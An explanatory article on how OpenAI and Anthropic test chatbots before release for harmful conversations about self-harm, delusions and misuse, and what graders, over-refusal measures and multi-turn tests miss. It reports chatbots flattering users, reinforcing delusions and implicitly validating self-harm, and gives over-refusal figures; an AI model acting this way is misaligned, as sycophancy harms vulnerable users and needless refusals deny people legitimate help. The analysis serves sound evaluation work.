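# How AI chatbots are tested for harmful conversations before release, and what the tests leave out

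## What happens to a chatbot between training and launch?

Release testing is the set of checks a company runs on a chatbot, or on a new version of one, before the public can use it. In some checks, software automatically grades the chatbot's answers to a set of questions. In others, people talk to the chatbot for a long time or deliberately try to make it misbehave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports the safety results of its big launches in documents called system cards. It described its whole sequence of checks in May 2025, just after an update had gone wrong, and has added more since.

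### The model and the product around it

A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that has learned to continue a piece of writing by training on a very large body of text. This phase is called pre-training. Post-training then turns the model into something that can hold a conversation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps in post-training. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal replies written by people or older models. It then writes its own replies, which OpenAI rates on several "reward signals", such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. How much weight each signal gets shapes the chatbot's final behaviour.

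Developers repeat post-training when they update a model already in use. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in the year to May 2025. Each combined many small changes that staff had tested separately, so release tests have to check the changes together, even if each looked fine alone.

ChatGPT's users always reach this model through a product, which has several other parts that affect what appears on the screen.

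The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything. When the GPT-4o update of April 2025 made ChatGPT much more flattering, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt late on a Sunday to limit the damage. It began restoring the older version of the model on Monday, and the rollback took about 24 hours. In between, people were using the same updated model with different instructions.

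A chatbot may also have memory, which carries details from earlier chats into new ones. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, including agreeing with harmful or false beliefs. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Classifiers are separate programs that scan text for forbidden content. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), they automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training, and they are stricter for minors and people who are not logged in. The company admitted that classifiers had failed to block some replies, usually because they rated the content as less serious than it was. A router can also send a conversation to a different model. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes using one for messages that show acute distress, so a person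 in distress may get a reply from a model other than the one they selected.

The newest layer carries safety information from one conversation to later ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that a specialised model writes about earlier signs of danger and that ChatGPT can draw on in a later chat. In internal tests across several conversations, safe replies in suicide and self-harm cases rose by 39% on the default model of the time. OpenAI had also trained the model to use such context, so the gain can't be credited to the notes alone. A test that runs the model on its own in a single new conversation does not cover this layer.

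OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT with its own rules, break reminders and alerts to parents. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

A score for the model alone can therefore overstate the product's risk, because a classifier would have stopped the bad reply, or understate it, because the test included no stored memories. Some product features, such as alerts to parents, are not part of the model, so questioning the model can't show whether they work. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, set up more than a dozen accounts to test the teen version of ChatGPT. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, in The Indian Express, reports that the group found alerts to parents about suicide,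 self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account and activating the alerts can take hours, and that most of the testing might have been over by then. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert.

### Three types of harmful conversation

In a misuse conversation, the user wants help harming other people, for instance by planning an attack or committing fraud. In a crisis conversation, the user is in danger. They may say so outright or reveal it gradually through hints, which is called indirect disclosure. In the third type, reinforcement, the chatbot's replies cause harm by feeding a delusion, deepening a dependence or encouraging an impulsive act. This can happen without anyone intending harm.

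In August 2025, OpenAI gave an example of how ChatGPT could reinforce a false belief. Someone who has not slept for two nights writes enthusiastically that they have realised they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The company wrote that ChatGPT might take this for play and subtly strengthen the idea by exploring it with curiosity. The message does not ask for forbidden information or mention distress.

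A conversation can mix types, and it can go on for months. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" for months, and the log is nearly 1,800 pages long. Her mother told NPR that Sophie's human therapist had no idea she was suicidal.

Misuse is the easiest of these to test for, because testers can often list the dangerous content in advance and check replies for it. Crises are harder, because the right reply may depend on something the user wrote an hour earlier. Reinforcement is harder still, because each reply can look kind when read alone.

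Release testing initially focused on misuse. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, and it tested their answers about suicide. But in May 2025, its release process had no test for sycophancy and did not yet include its research on emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on a chatbot, at the expense of other people or daily life). OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

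### How common these conversations are

The shares below are estimates from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). They cover signs of crisis and two conditions that reinforcement can worsen. The first column of head counts applies them to about 800 million weekly users, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* did at the time.

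| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

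The last column multiplies each share by 1.2 billion users and is not an OpenAI estimate. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* (October 7, 2026) gives the 1.2 billion figure but does not specify that these are weekly users. The calculation also assumes that the shares have stayed the same for a year, through several changes of model and audience. OpenAI does not seem to have published newer shares. Its February 2026 mental health update raised the user count to 900 million without revising them, and in August 2026 NPR was still multiplying the old 0.15% by 900 million to get 1.35 million people a week.

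OpenAI called the numbers an initial analysis that might change materially. One person can show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added up. The larger problem is that OpenAI has to accept some false alarms to find a useful portion of the real cases, and when the real cases are this rare, false alarms can make up much of the count. If a detector wrongly flagged just one user in a thousand, those errors alone would produce a reading of 0.1%, two thirds of the published 0.15% for suicidal intent. The published figure also misses people whose danger shows only by implication, because it covers only explicit indicators. The estimates show that a very large number of people are involved, but they aren't much more precise than that.

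### The checks, as of May 2025

OpenAI's post of May 2025 is useful because it indicates which checks were launch-blocking, meaning that a failure would stop or delay a release.

OpenAI runs offline evaluations on each candidate model, using fixed sets of test prompts on maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. These can reveal when a model has become worse at something the prompts cover. OpenAI used the results to estimate how useful the model would be, and did not say that a poor result would block a launch.

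Internal experts also spend a good deal of time talking to each candidate, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". These experts are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, and they can notice changes in manner that scores don't capture. Their unease alone could not stop a launch, and OpenAI released the April 2025 update even though some of them felt it was slightly off.

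OpenAI described the safety evaluations that could block a launch as "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", or misuse. It also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide or health, but its wording doesn't make clear whether a poor result on those tests would have delayed or blocked a release. It used tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stating false things) more to track progress than to block launches.

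OpenAI gave models that might be at the frontier of capability a further round of testing for catastrophic risks, to check whether a release could help someone carry out a cyberattack or create a biological weapon. It grouped this work with the safety evaluations that could block a launch. Outside organisations also take part. OpenAI lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims of its own) as examples of areas for independent evaluation, but not emotional conversations.

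Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. OpenAI's staff and outsiders both do it, to check whether safeguards against known harms work and to find harms nobody had thought of. According to OpenAI, the findings from red teaming had always been considered in the final decision. But the company reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new product features, so a routine update to ChatGPT's personality could reach the public without it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI said it published excerpts of outsiders' findings that both sides had agreed on or written, and kept the final say over what goes into system cards.

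The last step, after the safety tests and before the full launch, was a small A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a few real users and compared them with users of the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people preferred, and patterns of use. An A/B test will show if people dislike a new version, but it is bad at catching a chatbot that reinforces false beliefs, because a person may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI did not list this test as one that could block a launch either, though good A/B results helped get the April update released.

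### What OpenAI has added since

The steps still come in the same order. OpenAI's October 2025 overview runs from training through evaluations and red teaming to monitoring after release. But the tests' coverage has changed a good deal, so the May 2025 description of it is out of date. In that May post, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including personality, as reasons to block a launch, and it was already adding tests for sycophancy. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests, and the GPT-5.1 system card confirms that OpenAI made them part of its review before release. By February 2026, according to *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI had evaluation methods that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In August it added tests of the rules for under-18s to its system cards.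 For GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, OpenAI also reported on cases where the danger emerges from context, without an explicit harmful request from the user.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a newer check based on ordinary use. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and the old model's reply, and has the candidate model write a new one. Language models then grade the new replies against written rules to count how often the candidate misbehaves. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it registered its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before release. Across all the launches it studied, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about 10. OpenAI presented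 the method as a complement to the older tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts and which it still relied on for system cards and launch decisions.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. If, as estimated, 0.01% of messages show possible psychosis or mania, 200,000 messages contain about 20 of them, and a model that handled one in 20 badly would be at the limit of detection. For messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, the limit would be about one in 100. These figures are rough because the estimates and the simulations drew on different traffic. The simulation also regenerates only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful gain in accuracy from simulating more, but a single reply cannot show where the candidate model would have taken the conversation next.

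## How is a single reply tested, and what does the score mean?

Many of the safety scores in system cards come from the same basic procedure. A developer writes a rule, collects prompts that might lead a model to break it and has the model answer them. A language model, called the grader, then marks whether each reply follows the rule. The safe-reply rate is the share of replies that do. Its meaning depends on how hard the prompts were, how strict the rule was and how often the grader made mistakes.

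### From a written rule to a score

A developer testing how a chatbot answers messages about suicide and self-harm starts by writing down what counts as a bad reply, such as one that gives instructions or encouragement. The developer may also describe a good reply. Anthropic, for example, wants its Claude models to respond with care and to point people to helplines, professionals, or friends and family they trust.

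In December 2025, Anthropic described three classes of prompts, all invented for the test. Clearly concerning prompts include requests for self-harm methods, written as if by people in crisis. Benign prompts cover subjects such as suicide prevention research. Ambiguous prompts could be part of a story or a research project, or could express distress indirectly.

The model then answers each prompt, which in a single-turn test is one user message with no conversation before it. The developer has to decide whether to include the product's system prompt. Anthropic left the system prompt out of its December tests to get a clearer view of the model's own tendencies.

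Finally, the grader checks whether each reply breaks the rule. If 959 out of 1,000 replies pass, the safe-reply rate is 0.959. GPT-5.5 got that score for self-harm in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which calls the measure "not_unsafe".

The double negative is accurate, because a reply can avoid breaking OpenAI's policy without helping the user. If a rule bans only harmful content, a reply that ignores someone's distress and changes the subject could pass. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objects that the mental health tests in that card check only for policy violations, while he cares most about whether the reply helps or harms the user.

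### When the grader is wrong

A grader can miss an unsafe reply or flag a safe one. In this invented example, a grader catches 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. It marks 1,000 replies from each of three models, and the table shows the expected results.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies in 1,000 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Unsafe replies caught | 72 | 9 | 0 |
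| Safe replies wrongly flagged | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Total flagged | 81.2 | 18.9 | 10 |
| Reported safe-reply rate | 0.919 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| True safe-reply rate | 0.920 | 0.990 | 1.000 |

Model A's score is almost exactly right only because the grader's nine or so false alarms nearly cancel out the eight unsafe replies it missed. Model B is much safer, but its score is less accurate because just over half of its flagged replies are false alarms. Model C never gives an unsafe reply, but it still can't score above 0.990.

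This also makes progress hard to see near the top of the scale. If model B's developer halved its unsafe replies from 10 to 5, the number flagged would fall only from 18.9 to about 14.5, so a 50% reduction would look like one of about 25%.

The developer can correct for this if it knows the grader's error rates. If *u* is the true share of unsafe replies, the grader in the example flags a share *r* = 0.9*u* + 0.01(1 − *u*), so *u* = (*r* − 0.01) / 0.89. For model B, *r* is 0.0189, which gives the true 1%. To find the error rates, people have to label a sample of replies and compare their labels with the grader's.

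OpenAI published a comparison like this for a different grader, which detects misbehaviour by coding agents. The grader gave a severe rating 97.6% of the time on 21 transcripts that staff had labelled severe, and 69% of the time on 63 borderline ones. A grader's catch rate therefore depends on how obvious the bad cases are, and harmful replies to people in distress are often not obvious. OpenAI gave no such figures with its self-harm score.

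Systematic grader errors are worse than random ones because they can make one model look better than another. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text containing forbidden content. Its policies allow such translations. OpenAI left the score in the table and explained it in a note.

The scoring method can also favour longer replies. HealthBench, which OpenAI uses for health questions, partly answers thezvi's objection by awarding points for useful content, but a longer reply has more chances to earn them. GPT-5.1 originally scored 64.2 with replies averaging 4,222 characters, while GPT-5 scored 63.1 with replies averaging 2,904. OpenAI now subtracts about three points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers GPT-5.1's score to 50.9 and GPT-5's to 57.7.

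The score also depends on how strict the testers choose to make the grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model it released in September, describes the grading as "deliberately conservative". In conversations about illegal drugs, Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then add practical details meant to reduce harm. Many of these replies discouraged drug use, but the test counted them as failures because of the detail, so the model scored lower than it would have with a more lenient grader.

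Developers often use their own models as graders. thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.6* that most of that model's system card was Claude evaluating Claude. A grader from the same family may share the tested model's blind spots, so it could pass a bad reply. Human checks could catch such mistakes, and Anthropic says that people spot-check the model that judges its longer sycophancy tests.

### Why developers also measure over-refusal

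A model could get a perfect safe-reply rate by refusing to answer anything, but it would be useless to a student researching suicide prevention and might turn away someone who had finally decided to talk about how they felt. So developers also test the model with harmless prompts on the same sensitive subjects and measure the share it refuses, called the over-refusal rate.

Improving one rate can worsen the other because dangerous and harmless messages often look alike. A novelist and a person in crisis may use the same words. If a developer makes its model respond more cautiously to those words, the model will refuse more of the dangerous requests and probably more of the harmless ones too.

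Anthropic's September results show this happening. Anthropic tested prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. It ran them with no system prompt through the API, which other developers use to build Claude into their own products, and also with the system prompt of Claude.ai, its consumer chatbot.

| Model | Harmless replies, API | Harmless replies, Claude.ai | Over-refusals, API | Over-refusals, Claude.ai |
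|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

With the system prompt, all four models gave fewer harmful replies but refused more harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, the share of harmful replies fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from none to about one in 300. Harmless requests are presumably far more common than harmful ones in real use, so refusing even a small share of them can affect many people.

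A developer can sometimes improve one measure without worsening the other. On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 and gave harmless replies at almost the same rate. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from October, wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests, down from 3.05% for Haiku 4.5, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It still gave harmless replies to 99.71% of harmful requests.

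The over-refusal rate can also miss unhelpful replies. Anthropic counts the prompts with which a model "declined to engage", so a reply that buries its answer under warnings may not count as a refusal, even though the user would find it nearly as frustrating.

The table also shows how much a score depends on the product. Claude.ai has its own system prompt, while another company's app uses whatever instructions that company wrote, which may not mention self-harm. When Fable 5's underlying model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than before, Anthropic largely addressed this by updating the Claude.ai system prompt and left the training fix for later models. Other companies' apps don't automatically receive such an update. None of these tests included the further safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, such as real-time monitoring.

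### OpenAI's harder prompts

OpenAI used to report results on its Standard evaluations, but its models eventually did so well that the scores were no longer much use for measuring progress. When scores are that high, a grader's mistakes can also account for much of what it flags, as the invented example shows.

OpenAI replaced them in its system cards with Production Benchmarks. These are built around difficult cases from real use where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. A case can include earlier messages, but OpenAI grades only the last reply. The table shows five of the nine categories in the GPT-5.5 card. The three older models in it are the Thinking versions.

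| Subject | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.987 | 0.959 |
| Harassment | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.822 |
| Violence | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.846 |
| Hate | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 |

The new prompts separate the models much better, at least in categories such as harassment. But a small difference in scores can still mean a large relative difference in failures. On self-harm, GPT-5.5 scored 2.8 points below GPT-5.4 Thinking, and its failure rate was about three times as high (4.1% versus 1.3%).

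OpenAI concluded that the two models perform on par and that the declines in most categories were not statistically significant. It did not say which categories were the exceptions, and its table omits margins of error and the number of prompts, so readers can't check which declines could be due to chance. If the self-harm set had about 250 prompts, a fall of that size would be borderline significant by the usual standard. With 1,000 prompts, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Both estimates treat the two models' results as independent samples. The extremism score could have dropped from 1.000 to 0.925 because of three bad replies in a set of 40.

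OpenAI chose prompts that older models had handled badly. A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so some of those failures were probably bad luck, and even an unchanged model would get some of the prompts right on a second try. Part of a new model's improvement over those older models may come from this. The set is also weak at finding new problems, because a new model may fail in situations that older models handled well.

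OpenAI picked these prompts because they were hard, and it warns that the error rates on them do not represent average traffic. GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the harassment cases, but this doesn't mean that it harasses people, or helps them harass others, in 17.8% of conversations.

### Estimating the rate in ordinary use

For the GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 cards, OpenAI also estimated how often bad replies would occur in practice, using a method like the deployment simulation described earlier. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply in each of a broadly representative sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

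On this measure, about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies, or roughly one in 1,800, would be marked as potentially breaking the harassment policy. The model's failure rate on the hard prompts was more than 300 times as high. The hard prompts are better for checking whether a known weakness has improved, while the sample gives a better estimate of how often users will run into it.

With violations this rare, almost everything the hypothetical grader flagged would be a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that only 0.056% of replies would be flagged, so the labeling software can't be wrongly flagging much more than that. But we can't tell from this estimate how many of the flagged replies really broke the policy.

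OpenAI calls the method experimental and acknowledges that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. It can check them by having GPT-5.4 Thinking regenerate its own replies and comparing the results with what that model did in production. The two should match but sometimes don't, because traffic changes over time and it is hard to recreate everything the model had access to in the original conversation. OpenAI's earlier research found that the method could still predict whether a new model would cause a very large increase in bad replies.

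Removing personal details can distort the results. In a related test for deception, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspected that removing the details was causing false positives and affecting the two models differently, and planned to investigate further.

The estimates cover the model alone, so OpenAI expects the rates in the actual product to be lower.

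### Anthropic's scores on suicide and self-harm

Anthropic publishes separate single-turn results for suicide and self-harm. The first four rows below come from its December 2025 post, and the last four from its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1. "Safe replies" are replies the test counted as appropriate or harmless when a prompt suggested risk.

| Model | Safe replies, no system prompt | Over-refusals, no system prompt | Safe replies, Claude.ai | Over-refusals, Claude.ai |
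|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 0% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 0.075% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 0.075% | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.3% | 0% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 0.15% | 99.82% | 0.45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28% | 0.09% | 100% | 0.45% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 0% | 99.91% | 0.43% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 0% | 100% | 0.45% |

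The scores seem to have improved, with Opus 4.1 failing on 2.8% of the risky prompts and Fable 5.1 on 0.7%. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic routinely updates its tests, and older models get slightly different scores each time. Comparing scores across system cards can be misleading. On its broader test of harmful requests, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Opus 4.1 in 2025 and, a year later, 94.67% for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt. The lower score doesn't establish that Claude has become worse, because the tests had changed.

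Comparisons within the September card are safer, but the leading models' scores are too close to rank. Fable 5.1's score without the system prompt has a margin of error of 0.34 points, which is larger than the differences between its score and those of Opus 5 and Fable 5.

A score of 100% also doesn't rule out failures. If a model passes all *n* randomly chosen prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 1,000 prompts, that upper limit is 0.3%, and it applies only to prompts like those in the test. thezvi argued that when a model aces every test for a property, one should either presume it has the property or accept that the tests weren't good enough. For self-harm, there is good reason to think the tests are too easy, because Anthropic's own staff found faults that don't show up in the scores.

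Anthropic collected scores and also had policy experts read transcripts. The experts found that Fable 5.1 sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping, by acknowledging that it can bring relief, and sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help. These remarks always came in replies that discouraged self-harm and directed the user to other people, so a grader that gives each reply a single pass or fail could easily pass those replies. Before launch, Anthropic partly fixed the problem by adding a line to the Claude.ai system prompt telling Claude not to describe self-harm as effective.

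Results have not changed much with newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks after Fable 5.1, describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. Its overall rate of harmless replies was slightly lower, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In October, according to Help Net Security, Anthropic identified remaining weaknesses in how Haiku 5.5 handles sensitive conversations, including ones about self-harm and eating disorders. Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, on November 9, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026).

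The biggest gap in these results is the lack of scores for ambiguous prompts, the third class. In December 2025, Anthropic published single-turn scores only for clearly concerning and benign prompts. The September card also mentions ambiguous prompts, but its single-turn tables cover only the other two classes. Ambiguous prompts are difficult to score, since even clinicians can disagree about the best reply. But they include indirect expressions of distress, which a chatbot is more likely to miss than a plain request for a method of self-harm. Even if a model scores 100% on the published tests, people outside the company can't tell from them how well it handles someone who only hints at being in danger.

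## How are long and emotional conversations tested?

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, and that parts of the model's safety training can weaken as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT may correctly point the user to a hotline at first, but after many messages over a long time it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI did not say how many messages this takes.

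A single-turn test would check only the hotline reply, and the chatbot would pass. To find the later failure, a developer needs a multi-turn test, which covers several messages and replies. The developer can choose the earlier messages in advance, have a language model play the user, use a program to attack the chatbot, or ask people to test it.

### How small failure rates add up

Suppose a chatbot gives a safe reply 99% of the time and each reply is independent of the others. The chance that *n* replies in a row are all safe is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. For 50 replies this is about 61%, so roughly four in ten conversations of that length would contain at least one unsafe reply. The table shows this chance for other safe-reply rates and conversation lengths.

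| Safe-reply rate | 10 replies | 50 replies | 200 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |

The calculation only makes sense for replies that the chatbot could plausibly get wrong. Fifty messages about holiday plans carry little risk.

In a real conversation, though, one bad reply makes another more likely. A language model writes each reply by continuing the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it has already agreed that a user's neighbours are spying on him, more agreement is a natural continuation. A user whose false belief has just been confirmed will probably also press it harder.

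In an invented example, a chatbot's reply is unsafe 0.5% of the time after a safe reply and 50% of the time after an unsafe one. Over a long period, about 1% of its replies are unsafe. About 78% of 50-reply conversations stay safe throughout, compared with 61% if replies were independent with the same 1% average. The other conversations contain 2.2 unsafe replies on average, compared with 1.3 if replies were independent. For a given average, then, the simple formula, which assumes independence, overstates how many conversations contain an unsafe reply and understates how many unsafe replies those conversations contain.

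A single-turn test would give this chatbot a safe-reply rate of 99.5%. It would not measure the 50% figure, because the chatbot would have no earlier mistake to build on.

In Anthropic's December 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of risky single-turn prompts about suicide and self-harm, but in only 86% of the multi-turn conversations. If each reply independently had a 98.6% chance of being appropriate, the chance that every reply was appropriate would fall to 86% after about 11 replies. The two tests used different conversations, though, so this may not explain the gap.

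### Prefilled conversations

In a prefilled conversation, the developer supplies all the earlier messages, including the chatbot's. The transcript might contain 40 messages in which an older model gradually came to agree with a user's delusion. The new model receives this transcript as though it had written the older model's replies. It then writes the next reply, and a grader checks it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the company's offline tests as typically very long conversations seeded with bad replies from past models, which OpenAI considers close to a worst case. The tests measure whether a model can recover once a conversation has gone wrong. This corresponds to the 50% figure in the invented example, which a single-turn test misses.

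OpenAI had introduced test sets for mental health and emotional reliance a month earlier, each containing more than 1,000 difficult conversations. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August 15, 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with the October 3 version, using language models as graders. The figures below are from OpenAI's accompanying post and show how often each version behaved as the company wanted.

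| Subject | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

These improvements are big, but some of the gain may come from how OpenAI built the tests. As with its hard single-reply prompts, it chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. It also used the same written guides, which it calls taxonomies, to teach the model good behaviour and to measure its progress. The scores show that the model learned to follow the guides. If the guides were wrong about what helps someone with delusions, the model could learn the mistake and still score well.

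OpenAI also built a separate set of long conversations from real-world scenarios, again choosing ones where failure was likely. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in them, but the post does not define reliability. The figure could mean that 95% of whole conversations stayed safe, which would be a good result for such difficult material, or that 95% of individual replies were safe, in which case most long conversations could still contain a failure. OpenAI did publish a chart for one type of conversation, in which users ask for self-harm or suicide instructions. The chart showed that the October version was safer and that its safety held up better as the conversations got longer.

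Anthropic runs a similar test on real conversations with identifying details removed. It asks a newer Claude model to continue each conversation from a point where it has already become difficult. Real conversations have an advantage over invented ones because people write things test designers wouldn't think of, and may mention a serious problem while asking for help with homework.

Since the earlier messages don't change, a developer can give several models exactly the same conversation and compare their replies fairly. The fixed history is also the method's main weakness. The new model might never have made the mistakes in the transcript, so the test could be harder than real use. It might also make new mistakes that the transcript doesn't contain. It may depart more readily from replies in another model's style than from a position it has taken itself. The test also stops after one reply,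 so it can't show whether a model that recovers will slip back two messages later.

### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person. It writes the first message, then reads each of the chatbot's answers before writing the next one, so a chatbot that encourages a delusion will get a different response than one that gently questions it. After the conversation, a grader checks the chatbot's replies.

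OpenAI's version of these tests, which it calls "dynamic" evaluations, covers mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated users are realistic but designed to push the model towards a bad reply. OpenAI introduced the method to find problems that only emerge over a long exchange, and because models had reached the top of the scale on some earlier tests.

OpenAI's standard tests grade only the final reply. The dynamic tests grade every reply and report the share that doesn't break the safety policies. A score of 0.937 means that 6.3% of replies broke the policies, but it doesn't show how many conversations went wrong. In 100 conversations of 20 replies each, that would be 126 bad replies. They could all come from seven conversations that were unsafe almost throughout, or they could be spread across all 100, with one or two in each. OpenAI's system cards don't give the number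 of conversations, their length or the share that stayed safe from start to finish.

The table shows the main results from four cards OpenAI published in 2026: the April card for GPT-5.5, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) from May, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) from July, and the August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026). Instant models answer with little or no separate reasoning. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, with Sol the largest and Luna the cheapest.

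| Card | Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.937 |
| May | GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.913 |
| July | GPT-5.5 | 0.820 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.991 | 0.953 | 0.856 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.985 | 0.976 | 0.947 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.989 | 0.957 | 0.905 |
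| August | GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.996 | 0.965 | 0.839 |
| August | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.967 |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol, new version | 0.981 | 0.961 | 0.901 |
| August | GPT-5.6 Luna, new version | 0.977 | 0.965 | 0.911 |

Self-harm is usually the weakest of the three subjects. In the April card, GPT-5.5 broke the self-harm rules in 6.3% of replies, compared with 2.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its failure rate on OpenAI's hard prompts about self-harm had also roughly tripled. The decline is less likely to be due to chance because it appeared in both tests, although they may share a grader or some rules. A larger model isn't necessarily safer. Terra, which is cheaper than Sol, did much better on self-harm.

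The strangest result is the fall in GPT-5.5's mental health score, from 0.981 in April to 0.820 in July. The share of bad replies rose about ninefold, from 1.9% to 18%, and the card doesn't explain why. OpenAI warns that scores for older models come from recent versions and "may vary slightly" from earlier cards, but this change is much larger. Elsewhere in the card, it also cautions against comparing results on its Production Benchmarks with scores from outside the table, because policies, graders and test data change.

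GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking have exactly the same dynamic scores in both cards, to three decimal places. A model's replies vary from one run to the next, so identical scores would be very unlikely if OpenAI had retested these models. It probably copied their old scores and retested only GPT-5.5. If the test became harder between the two cards, Sol's July scores can be compared with GPT-5.5's but not with GPT-5.4 Thinking's, although all three are in the same table. The other possibility is that the test stayed the same and GPT-5.5 became much worse after an update. That would be more worrying, and it can't be ruled out from the published numbers.

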